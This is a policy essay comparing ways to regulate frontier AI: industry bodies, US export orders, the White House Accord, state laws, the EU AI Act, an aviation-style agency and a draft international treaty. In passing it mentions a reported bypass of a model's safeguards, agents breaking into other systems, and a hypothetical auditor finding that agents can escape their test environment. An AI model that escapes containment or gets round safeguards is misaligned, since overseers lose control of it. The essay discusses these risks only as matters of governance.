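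Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that FINRA works only because it is backed by nearly a century of securities law and the SEC approves what it does. They cite the former Treasury official Graham Steele, whose *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) similarly draws on finance to argue that self-regulation has a narrow role under public oversight. SAFA, as reported, would start with neither a comparable body of law nor an agency to oversee it.

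### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that all members had to adopt. The association could expel members for ignoring the codes, but for years it expelled no one.

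Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used public records of toxic emissions to compare about 3,600 facilities owned by around 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and allowed for the size and type of each facility. Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to take part. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggest they improved more slowly.

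Dirty firms may have joined to look better. But firms that choose to join can differ from the rest in ways the data don't show, so the comparison can't prove that the programme itself slowed their progress. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a statistical method designed to deal with this problem. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

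But in a companion paper covering 2,963 plants, the same two researchers estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while its neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Members therefore had good reason to learn from each other how to prevent explosions, and less reason to spend money on cleaner air. If that is right, an industry-run AI body could do well at helping developers contain their agents, since no developer wants its agents breaking into other companies. It would probably do worse at pacing, because a developer that races keeps the gains while everyone else shares the risk.

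The strongest example in favour of self-regulation comes from nuclear power. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs an American nuclear power station belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each station roughly every two years. INPO shows the grades to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

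In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 the typical number was zero, INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that year. It's hard to say how much of the decline INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there is no comparison group, and government rules and the utilities' equipment changed over the same years.

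INPO also had a regulator behind it. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the station to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. The shutdown had made INPO's advice much harder to ignore.

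The utilities also had less to lose by cooperating. In the 1980s most of them sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so one could show another how it ran a reactor without losing customers. They also knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share this worry to some extent, since the Hugging Face attack brought calls for restraint on the whole industry. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and an inspector borrowed from one would learn a lot about the other's next model.

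### When a standards body turns on a rival

A body too weak to stop its strongest members can still badly harm a small competitor. In the 1960s McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, began selling a version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

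The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the safety code for boilers. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part. He and other executives met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they planned a letter asking whether a device with a time delay would satisfy the code. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter to ASME, whose staff passed it to Hardin to answer. His reply, on ASME letterhead, implied that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

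Hydrolevel eventually heard about the letter and complained. By then James was chairman of the subcommittee. He stayed out of the subcommittee's review but helped draft a crucial sentence of ASME's response. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though it had not approved their scheme or gained from it. A jury had put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million before damages were tripled, but the company was already out of business.

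The boiler code was only a private society's recommendation until governments adopted it. By the time of the ruling, 46 states and almost every Canadian province had done so. A SAFA certificate could gain similar force if large customers, insurers or governments began to require it.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an entire rival technology. Builders run electrical wires through protective tubes, which were traditionally steel. Indian Head made plastic ones, and in 1980 it asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve them in its widely adopted electrical code. A technical panel agreed, and the proposal went to a members' vote at the association's annual meeting.

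Steel producers, including Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal to allow plastic, at a cost of over $100,000. At the meeting, organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them where to sit and how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies said they feared that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes, and the jury found that they had not broken the association's rules. The Supreme Court still refused to treat their campaign as lobbying protected from antitrust law, because they had an economic interest in the result and the association was a private body without official authority.

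Suppose SAFA requires developers to be able to withdraw a faulty model within a day. Larkfield, which sells closed models, asks a SAFA committee whether Brennock's open-weight model can comply. The model probably can't, because Brennock doesn't control the copies on other people's machines. If a Larkfield employee helps write the committee's answer, Brennock is in roughly the same position as Hydrolevel, even if the answer is technically correct.

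SAFA would need to publish the question and the name of whoever asked it, and give Brennock a chance to respond before the committee ruled. Employees of competing firms could provide technical evidence but should have no part in drafting the ruling, since James did his damage after he had stepped aside. SAFA would also have to give written reasons and allow an appeal to people with no stake in either company. All of this would have to happen quickly, because a six-month appeal could outlast the model's commercial life.

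The vote on plastic tubes calls for a different safeguard. SAFA could fix the number of votes for each kind of interest and bar anyone who joined after a proposal became public from voting on it. This would stop anyone from packing a vote with new members at the last minute, but it wouldn't stop the three founders from controlling the outcome if they held most of the votes from the start.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, would go further and keep industry money out of standards-writing altogether. They would have companies pay for shared testing equipment and separate public-interest institutions do the evaluations. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They also want each developer to commit money and access to its internal models together for several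 years, so that it can't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. They note that evaluators now generally need the developer's agreement for each release they examine.

### Would the founders write rules for themselves?

The charge of regulatory capture could hold even if no one rigs a vote. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would naturally write rules around the dangers they have studied and the precautions they already take. All three sell access to closed models, so they can monitor users, fix a vulnerability after release and cut off a customer. Hassabis's proposed standards include watermarking AI-generated images and dealing with critical vulnerabilities after release. An open-weight developer can include a watermark and publish a fix, but it can't make anyone keep the watermark or install the fix. A requirement that looks neutral could therefore push open models off the market.

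Compliance also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. If testing, audits and extra security cost $20 million per model, that is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $40 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. A month's delay is also worse for a firm with only one product. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the leading laboratories already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a certification process requires.

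Once customers and insurers expected SAFA's approval, its founders would help decide what their competitors must do to stay in business. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. His objection, according to The Straits Times, is about who draws them up, who has a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

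Private lobbying by one of the founders makes this harder to dismiss. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with lawmakers would have overridden state rules on disclosure and incident reporting. It would also have let companies pay their own evaluators and made it very hard to block a dangerous model. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

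Hassabis answers much of the charge in his July essay. Models below the frontier, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. A set of regularly updated benchmarks would define the frontier, any organisation could qualify by building a good enough model, and the same rules would apply to open and closed models from every country. The board would include open-source representatives, and the body would eventually write its own secret tests without help from the laboratories. The essay doesn't specify whether independent members would have a majority on the board, but Hassabis said they should in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

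The founders can also argue that they would be evaluated first. If SAFA's initial evaluations leave out Meta and most open-source developers, the early costs and delays will fall mainly on Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which weakens the charge that they want to suppress competition. Kahn reports that even Sacks, who later accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, said in July that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

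This reply works for small startups, as long as SAFA keeps raising its benchmarks. If it left them unchanged while cheap models improved, it would soon be regulating firms far from the frontier. The exemption helps much less when a newcomer is about to catch up, because it ends just as the firm becomes a serious competitor. Kahn describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A body that left out such a model would be asking its members to slow down while a close competitor carried on. If it included the model, the competitor could fairly object to being judged by rules that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped to write.

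An independent majority and a proper appeal would make that objection much weaker. The founders could adopt both without waiting for Washington, and whether they do will be better evidence of their intentions than the shortlist for chief executive. But neither would require Moonshot or Meta to take part. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understands the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wants a precise plan for making them mandatory. SAFA's founders can't make the rules mandatory themselves, because that takes a government with the power to keep an untested model off the market.

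## Could a national or European regulator decide the disputes?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched only days earlier. Within hours Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Commerce lifted the order 18 days later. A government can therefore make a developer obey a ruling at once, which SAFA can't do. But the US government had no settled procedure for reaching this one.

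### Eighteen days in June

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new frontier models up to 30 days before release. Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the executive order explicitly disclaimed any licensing system. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to the think tank CEPA.

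Then security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also builds its own models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The letter covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it shut out every customer.

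The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Sacks said the bypass could help make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and adds that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but neither side explained what had changed technically (NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026)), so an outsider still can't tell who was right.

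The Commerce Department had done all four jobs itself. It chose the target by naming two models, judged the facts, made the ruling and imposed the consequence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision because this kind of letter doesn't require them to. He denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, according to S&P Global (2026).

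Relations between the government and Anthropic were also bad. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking skills. Some people suspected retaliation. Rasser argues that the order was a failure even if the government's technical case was sound, because nobody independent had to check it. That seems right, since outsiders could not have told a fair ruling from a vindictive one.

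Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme. This threat makes the scheme less than fully voluntary. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

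### Is a chatbot's reply an export?

Export controls normally stop a company from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The Commerce Department would therefore have to show that someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer has received the technology.

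Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it is. A user never sees the model's weights (its parameters) or source code, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. But the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though people can reconstruct source code from them with enough effort.

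The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he finds its legal theory plausible because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't already cover it.

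On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government, arguing that no statute authorised the order. The export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution. The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Losing a product for 18 days is serious for a company, but few courts can decide a novel question about federal power in that time.

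### Washington's voluntary system

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, works by agreement with developers. Rasser counts more than 40 evaluations and agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, which he puts at a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. It can tell a developer that a model is dangerous but has no power of its own to stop the release, and the commerce secretary can dismiss its head at any time.

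On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This includes checking for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and making sure that models don't break into other systems.
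2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer is broader than most American rules because it covers training. But Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and sets no qualifications for auditors. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the audits.

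Suppose Larkfield's auditor reports that the company's agents can escape their test environment, and Larkfield's engineers disagree. The dispute goes to a committee of Larkfield's own board. If the committee sides with the engineers, the auditor has nowhere to appeal. Nobody has to tell Brennock about the dispute, though it may be racing Larkfield to finish a similar model.

Officials and the companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December, according to CNA. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and have announced a process for keeping its models out of systems they aren't supposed to enter. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards they are supposed to check.

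The work due by these dates is useful for safety if the companies do it well, but it does not limit the pace of development. A company could meet every date while training new models as fast as its chips allow.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, won't fill the gap soon, because nothing announced so far would let it settle a dispute between developers. Its senior officials are to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February. Trump told it to ensure that "America continues to lead the World", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

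### What the states can do

Several states have passed binding laws, but these are mostly about disclosure. Amodei lists three that Anthropic supported: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He says such laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents.

SB 53 also regulates development to a small extent. Large developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The state attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report, and a court then decides whether it broke the law. But the state can't order a developer to hold back a model on the basis of an alarming assessment.

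New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. The governor negotiated amendments that moved the law towards California's disclosure model, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027.

Two other Californian bills dealt with who should do the checking. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and give the developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. This would have created something close to an official version of SAFA. Developers would also have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have needed to inspect the certifiers closely. The other bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register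 of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

A drawback of separate state rules is that one model may face different definitions in each state. The rules also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Florida asks a judge to stop OpenAI

Florida has tried to restrain development with laws that don't mention AI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, including children. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. On 28 September he asked the court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*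 (2026).

His motion quotes Altman and other AI leaders saying that governments need to act. It says the companies have asked the government to "tie them to the mast" and that Florida is happy to help. OpenAI replied that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*).

A state judge in rural Highlands County, Florida, could decide whether OpenAI may train its next model, after a federal judge sent the case back to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida is seeking an emergency order and argues that it doesn't have to prove irreparable harm, as those requesting such orders usually must (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

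An order granting the whole request would reach further into development than the state disclosure laws do. But the judge would have to decide, without guidance from a statute, what counts as a new model, who is independent enough to approve it and how safe it has to be. Misleading parents about a chatbot is also an odd legal basis for controlling research in another state. A narrower order about minors or advertising would fit the claims much better.

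OpenAI's objection is self-interested but correct. An order against one firm puts it in the worst position in the earlier payoff table, pacing while its rival races. A general rule would have to apply to Anthropic, Google and Meta as well.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is a regulator with binding powers over frontier models. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

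The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can dispute this classification. Suppose Brennock trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations that is good at translation and little else. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model isn't dangerous despite its size. The Commission decides. If Brennock loses, it can ask for a reassessment after six months, or challenge the decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice.

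When it suspects a breach, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or send in independent experts. It can then fine the developer and require it to fix the problem, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. This is the most complete existing arrangement for doing the four jobs. The legislature chose the target, the Commission can find the facts and rule, and a court can correct the Commission's decisions.

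The courts are slow, though. The Commission fined Google in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The General Court upheld most of the decision in November 2021, and the Court of Justice ended the case in September 2024. A Commission decision normally stays in force during an appeal unless a judge suspends it, so a dangerous model wouldn't have to stay on sale while the courts decided. But a developer that the Commission had wrongly kept out of Europe might not win its case until long after the model was obsolete.

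For pacing, the Act's larger weakness is that it focuses on models that reach the market and generally excludes earlier research, testing and development. Huijts argues that it may therefore not cover incidents in a company's own test environment, such as the Hugging Face attack, and that another European law, the Digital Services Act, helps little when the model isn't part of a regulated platform or search engine.

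Suppose Larkfield finishes a model that doubles the speed of its research. Instead of selling the model, Larkfield uses it for six months to build a successor, and then sells the successor in Europe. The successor has to comply with the Act, but the first model, which did more to speed up the race, may never have to.

The gap is somewhat narrower than this example suggests. A developer that intends to sell a model must consider risks from its development as well as its use, and the EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to assess those risks during training. The Act's preamble also exempts internal use only if it isn't essential to providing a product to others and doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that Larkfield's first model was essential to the product it eventually sold. Larkfield would reply that nobody outside the company used the model, and that by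 the Commission's reasoning the Act would cover every internal tool. A court might accept either argument.

### An agency modelled on aviation

In a June essay, published the same month as the order against his company, Amodei proposes that the United States regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. His proposed agency could block or reverse a release if tests for four dangers, from hacking to automated research, showed that a model was too risky. A government agency could run the tests itself or license and inspect private organisations to run them. He wants the law to confine the agency to these four dangers and protect developers from "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

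Anthropic said in its June statement that it supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. OpenAI wrote in a June report, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. It added that the pace of AI shouldn't be left to any one laboratory, company or interest group.

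This is consistent with OpenAI's objections to the government choosing GPT-5.6's customers and to Florida's motion. Both measures applied to one company, and no legislature had written a rule for them. But supporting a law is easy before it exists, so a better test will be whether OpenAI accepts the first ruling that goes against its interests.

The table compares this agency with the other public options.

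| Option | Who writes the rule | Who rules on a dispute | Who hears an appeal | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | CAISI and the developer | Nobody, as CAISI only reports results | Nobody | Mostly models close to release |
| White House Accord | The companies | A committee of the developer's board | Nobody | Training and release, without legal force |
| Export-control order | Commerce Department, under a statute | Commerce Department | Federal courts, on narrow grounds | Access by foreigners, including staff |
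| State disclosure laws | State legislatures | State courts | State appeals courts | Mainly information about risks |
| Florida's request | The judge, on the state's proposal | The same judge | Florida appeals courts | Development by OpenAI |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | European Commission | General Court, then Court of Justice | Models sold in Europe, and some of their development |
| Aviation-style agency | Congress and the agency | The agency | Federal courts | Release, and training in Amodei's November version |

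The agency Amodei described in June would share the European law's main weakness, because a developer could still use a blocked model to build the next one. Only the powers over training he added in November would restrain that part of the race.

### Is a regulator too slow, or too ignorant?

Amodei concedes that legislation moves very slowly. He writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress may need to act. He also accepts that regulators often lack the information to weigh benefits against drawbacks, and that a new technology's effects are hard to foresee until they are difficult to control. These were his reasons for supporting only disclosure rules in 2023 and 2024. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to regulate directly.

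An agency could act much faster than the legislature that created it, but aviation isn't an encouraging model. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while AI developers are often only months ahead of their rivals.

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy think tank, proposes a 30-day review that would run mostly alongside the developer's own safety tests. For an urgent threat, the agency could hold a 72-hour review, impose a temporary restriction and then publish written findings within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

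He thinks three days is enough because the agency would only have to check a specific claim against tests it had already done. The agency would also have milder remedies. It might require a patch and monitoring for a narrow flaw, or restrict who can use the model for a more serious one. If this procedure had existed on 12 June, officials would have had until 15 June to check Amazon's claim. The full procedure might have taken longer than the 18-day suspension, but most customers could probably have kept using Fable 5 in the meantime.

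Aviation law has a useful model for urgent appeals. When the FAA suspends a certificate in an emergency, the suspension takes effect immediately. The holder has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60.

An appeal of this kind would matter to developers because models have short commercial lives. If a model has six months before its successor replaces it, a wrongful 60-day suspension takes up a third of that time, compared with about 4% if an independent board lifts the suspension after a week. In the penalty model, winning a slow appeal does little to reduce q, the chance of punishing an innocent firm, because the firm has already lost most of what it stood to lose. But if the firm could keep selling during the appeal, it would lose less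 by breaking the rule. A quick decision on whether the emergency is real limits both problems.

The regulator's dependence on the companies is harder to fix, and the FAA's record shows the danger. The agency let Boeing's employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash, after many other countries had.

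An AI agency would be at least as tempted to rely on the developers, because they have the models, the computers and most of the experts. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. That money would help, as would his proposals for higher pay, staff on loan from the National Security Agency and several competing evaluators. But the agency's inspectors may still earn a fraction of what the developers' engineers do, and may have trouble noticing what those engineers have left out.

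Rasser also wants the agency's leaders to have fixed, staggered terms, so that a president can't easily control it. These terms may give less protection than they appear to, because in 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let Trump remove leaders of independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

Trump is the most immediate obstacle to a federal regulator. He has rejected a slowdown, and Congress would need his signature or two-thirds of both houses to pass Amodei's plan. He doesn't oppose all controls, though. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in May that the White House was considering a security review before release and compared it to drug approval. The June order was far more drastic. Trump might accept an agency that checks models for security flaws, but an agency meant to slow research would contradict his stated policy.

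### What would be left for the judges?

A developer that lost a case before an American agency could normally challenge the ruling in federal court. Under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, judges used to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view if they find its reasoning persuasive.

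The case began when fishing companies objected to paying for the observers they had to carry, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute let the regulator put observers on the boats but didn't clearly specify who should pay for them in the companies' fishery. A law that required AI companies to admit embedded evaluators without specifying who pays for them would invite a similar lawsuit.

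Suppose Congress requires approval for any "training run" above 10²⁷ operations. Larkfield trains a model in two stages, three weeks apart, and the agency counts them as one run and rules that Larkfield broke the law. Before 2024, a court that found the phrase "training run" unclear would probably have accepted the agency's reading. Now the judge would decide what the phrase means, and could side with Larkfield even if the agency's reading was reasonable.

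The judge would defer more to the agency on the facts. If Larkfield disputed the number of operations, the court would usually accept the agency's count as long as the record contained enough evidence for it. *Loper Bright* therefore matters most in disputes that remain after inspectors have agreed on every number. In those disputes, the agency's experts would argue their case, and a judge with no special knowledge of AI would decide.

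Congress can avoid some of this by letting the agency adopt any reasonable definition of a training run, which *Loper Bright* allows. Judges would then check that the agency had stayed within its authority and explained its choice. Congress could also delegate the definition of a phrase such as "unacceptable risk", which no legislature could define precisely for models that don't exist yet. But broad wording gives the agency more room for favouritism, which conflicts with Amodei's demand for protection against arbitrary decisions.

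Stretching an old statute to cover AI would be riskier, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Rasser describes the doctrine as central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against Trump's emergency tariffs, and Legion relied on it in its lawsuit over Fable 5. A new AI law with specific powers would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than another letter from the Commerce Department.

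Even with such a law, an agency would usually have to publish a proposed definition and consider comments before making it binding. That often takes a year or more, while Larkfield found its loophole in three weeks. Congress could let the agency issue a temporary definition immediately, with an expiry date, and finish the consultation afterwards.

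## Could an international authority bind developers in rival countries?

Even if Congress gave an American agency every power Amodei wants, it could bind only companies that operate or sell in the United States. The European Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from training one and using it in China. A government that slows its own developers therefore faces the same choice as Larkfield in the payoff table, with rival countries in place of rival firms.

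Under a treaty, each government would promise to impose the same limits on developers in its territory. Treaties generally bind states, so each country would still need its own law and regulator to control its companies. But a government that suspected another of breaking its promise could complain to a treaty body. That body could also set a single definition of terms such as "training run", which an American judge and a Chinese official might otherwise interpret differently.

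Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft would do much more than slow AI development. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

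They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for this. The draft is still useful because it is specific enough to show what would happen if one country accused another.

### An accusation against Brazil

Suppose Brennock is based in Brazil, which has joined the agreement. American intelligence suspects the firm of training a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit, in a data centre that was supposed to run only finished models.

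The United States notifies Brazil and informs the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and the Director-General, who heads its technical body. Under Article XI, Brazil must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10 days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even 5 may be too long for AI. Brazil replies that Brennock's chips were used only to answer customers' questions.

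If the United States isn't satisfied, it can ask the Council to rule and to order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council agrees, Brazil has 24 hours to open the data centre. In the meantime, officials from another member country may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Brazil and the United States must both approve the inspectors. If everyone acts as fast as possible, the inspectors could enter the data centre six days after the first notice.

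The technical body can then collect more documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution, but the Council decides whether Brazil broke the agreement. Brazil can't defend itself by arguing that the model is harmless, because Article II treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids long arguments about how dangerous a model is, but it also means that an oversized translation model would count as a threat to humanity unless the technical body had exempted it beforehand.

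The draft also deals quite well with Larkfield's trick of splitting one training run into two. The second stage's operations count towards the same total if it is part of the same run, and it has a separate limit of 10²³ operations if it is post-training. Larkfield could still follow a first run of 9 × 10²³ with twenty post-training runs of 9 × 10²² each. Every run would be within its limit, though the total would reach 2.7 × 10²⁴. But the inspectors must approve each run in advance, so they could refuse once they saw the pattern.

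If the Council rules against Brazil, it can require more monitoring, make Brazil give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The draft provides no appeal. It also sets no deadline for the ruling, so a procedure that begins with a 36-hour deadline could take months.

The United States doesn't have to wait for the ruling. Article XII lets any member take protective action on credible evidence if the action is necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member must try other measures first, such as sanctions. It must also publish a statement of what it is targeting and when it will stop. Scher and colleagues hope that Article XI is fast enough that countries will wait, but they accept that no treaty can restrain a government that thinks its security is at stake.

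### Two votes and two vetoes

The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others later.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Either country's inspectors |
| Changing the research restrictions in an emergency | The Director-General, for 30 days | Either Council member, at the latest when the 30 days end |
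| Ordering a challenge inspection | The Council, by consensus | Either Council member |
| Finding that a country broke the agreement | The Council, by consensus | Either Council member |
| Taking protective action | Any member country | Nobody beforehand |

In Brazil's case, both votes belong to the countries where Brennock's strongest competitors are based. Brennock could reasonably complain, as Hydrolevel did about the boiler committee, that its competitors' allies were judging it.

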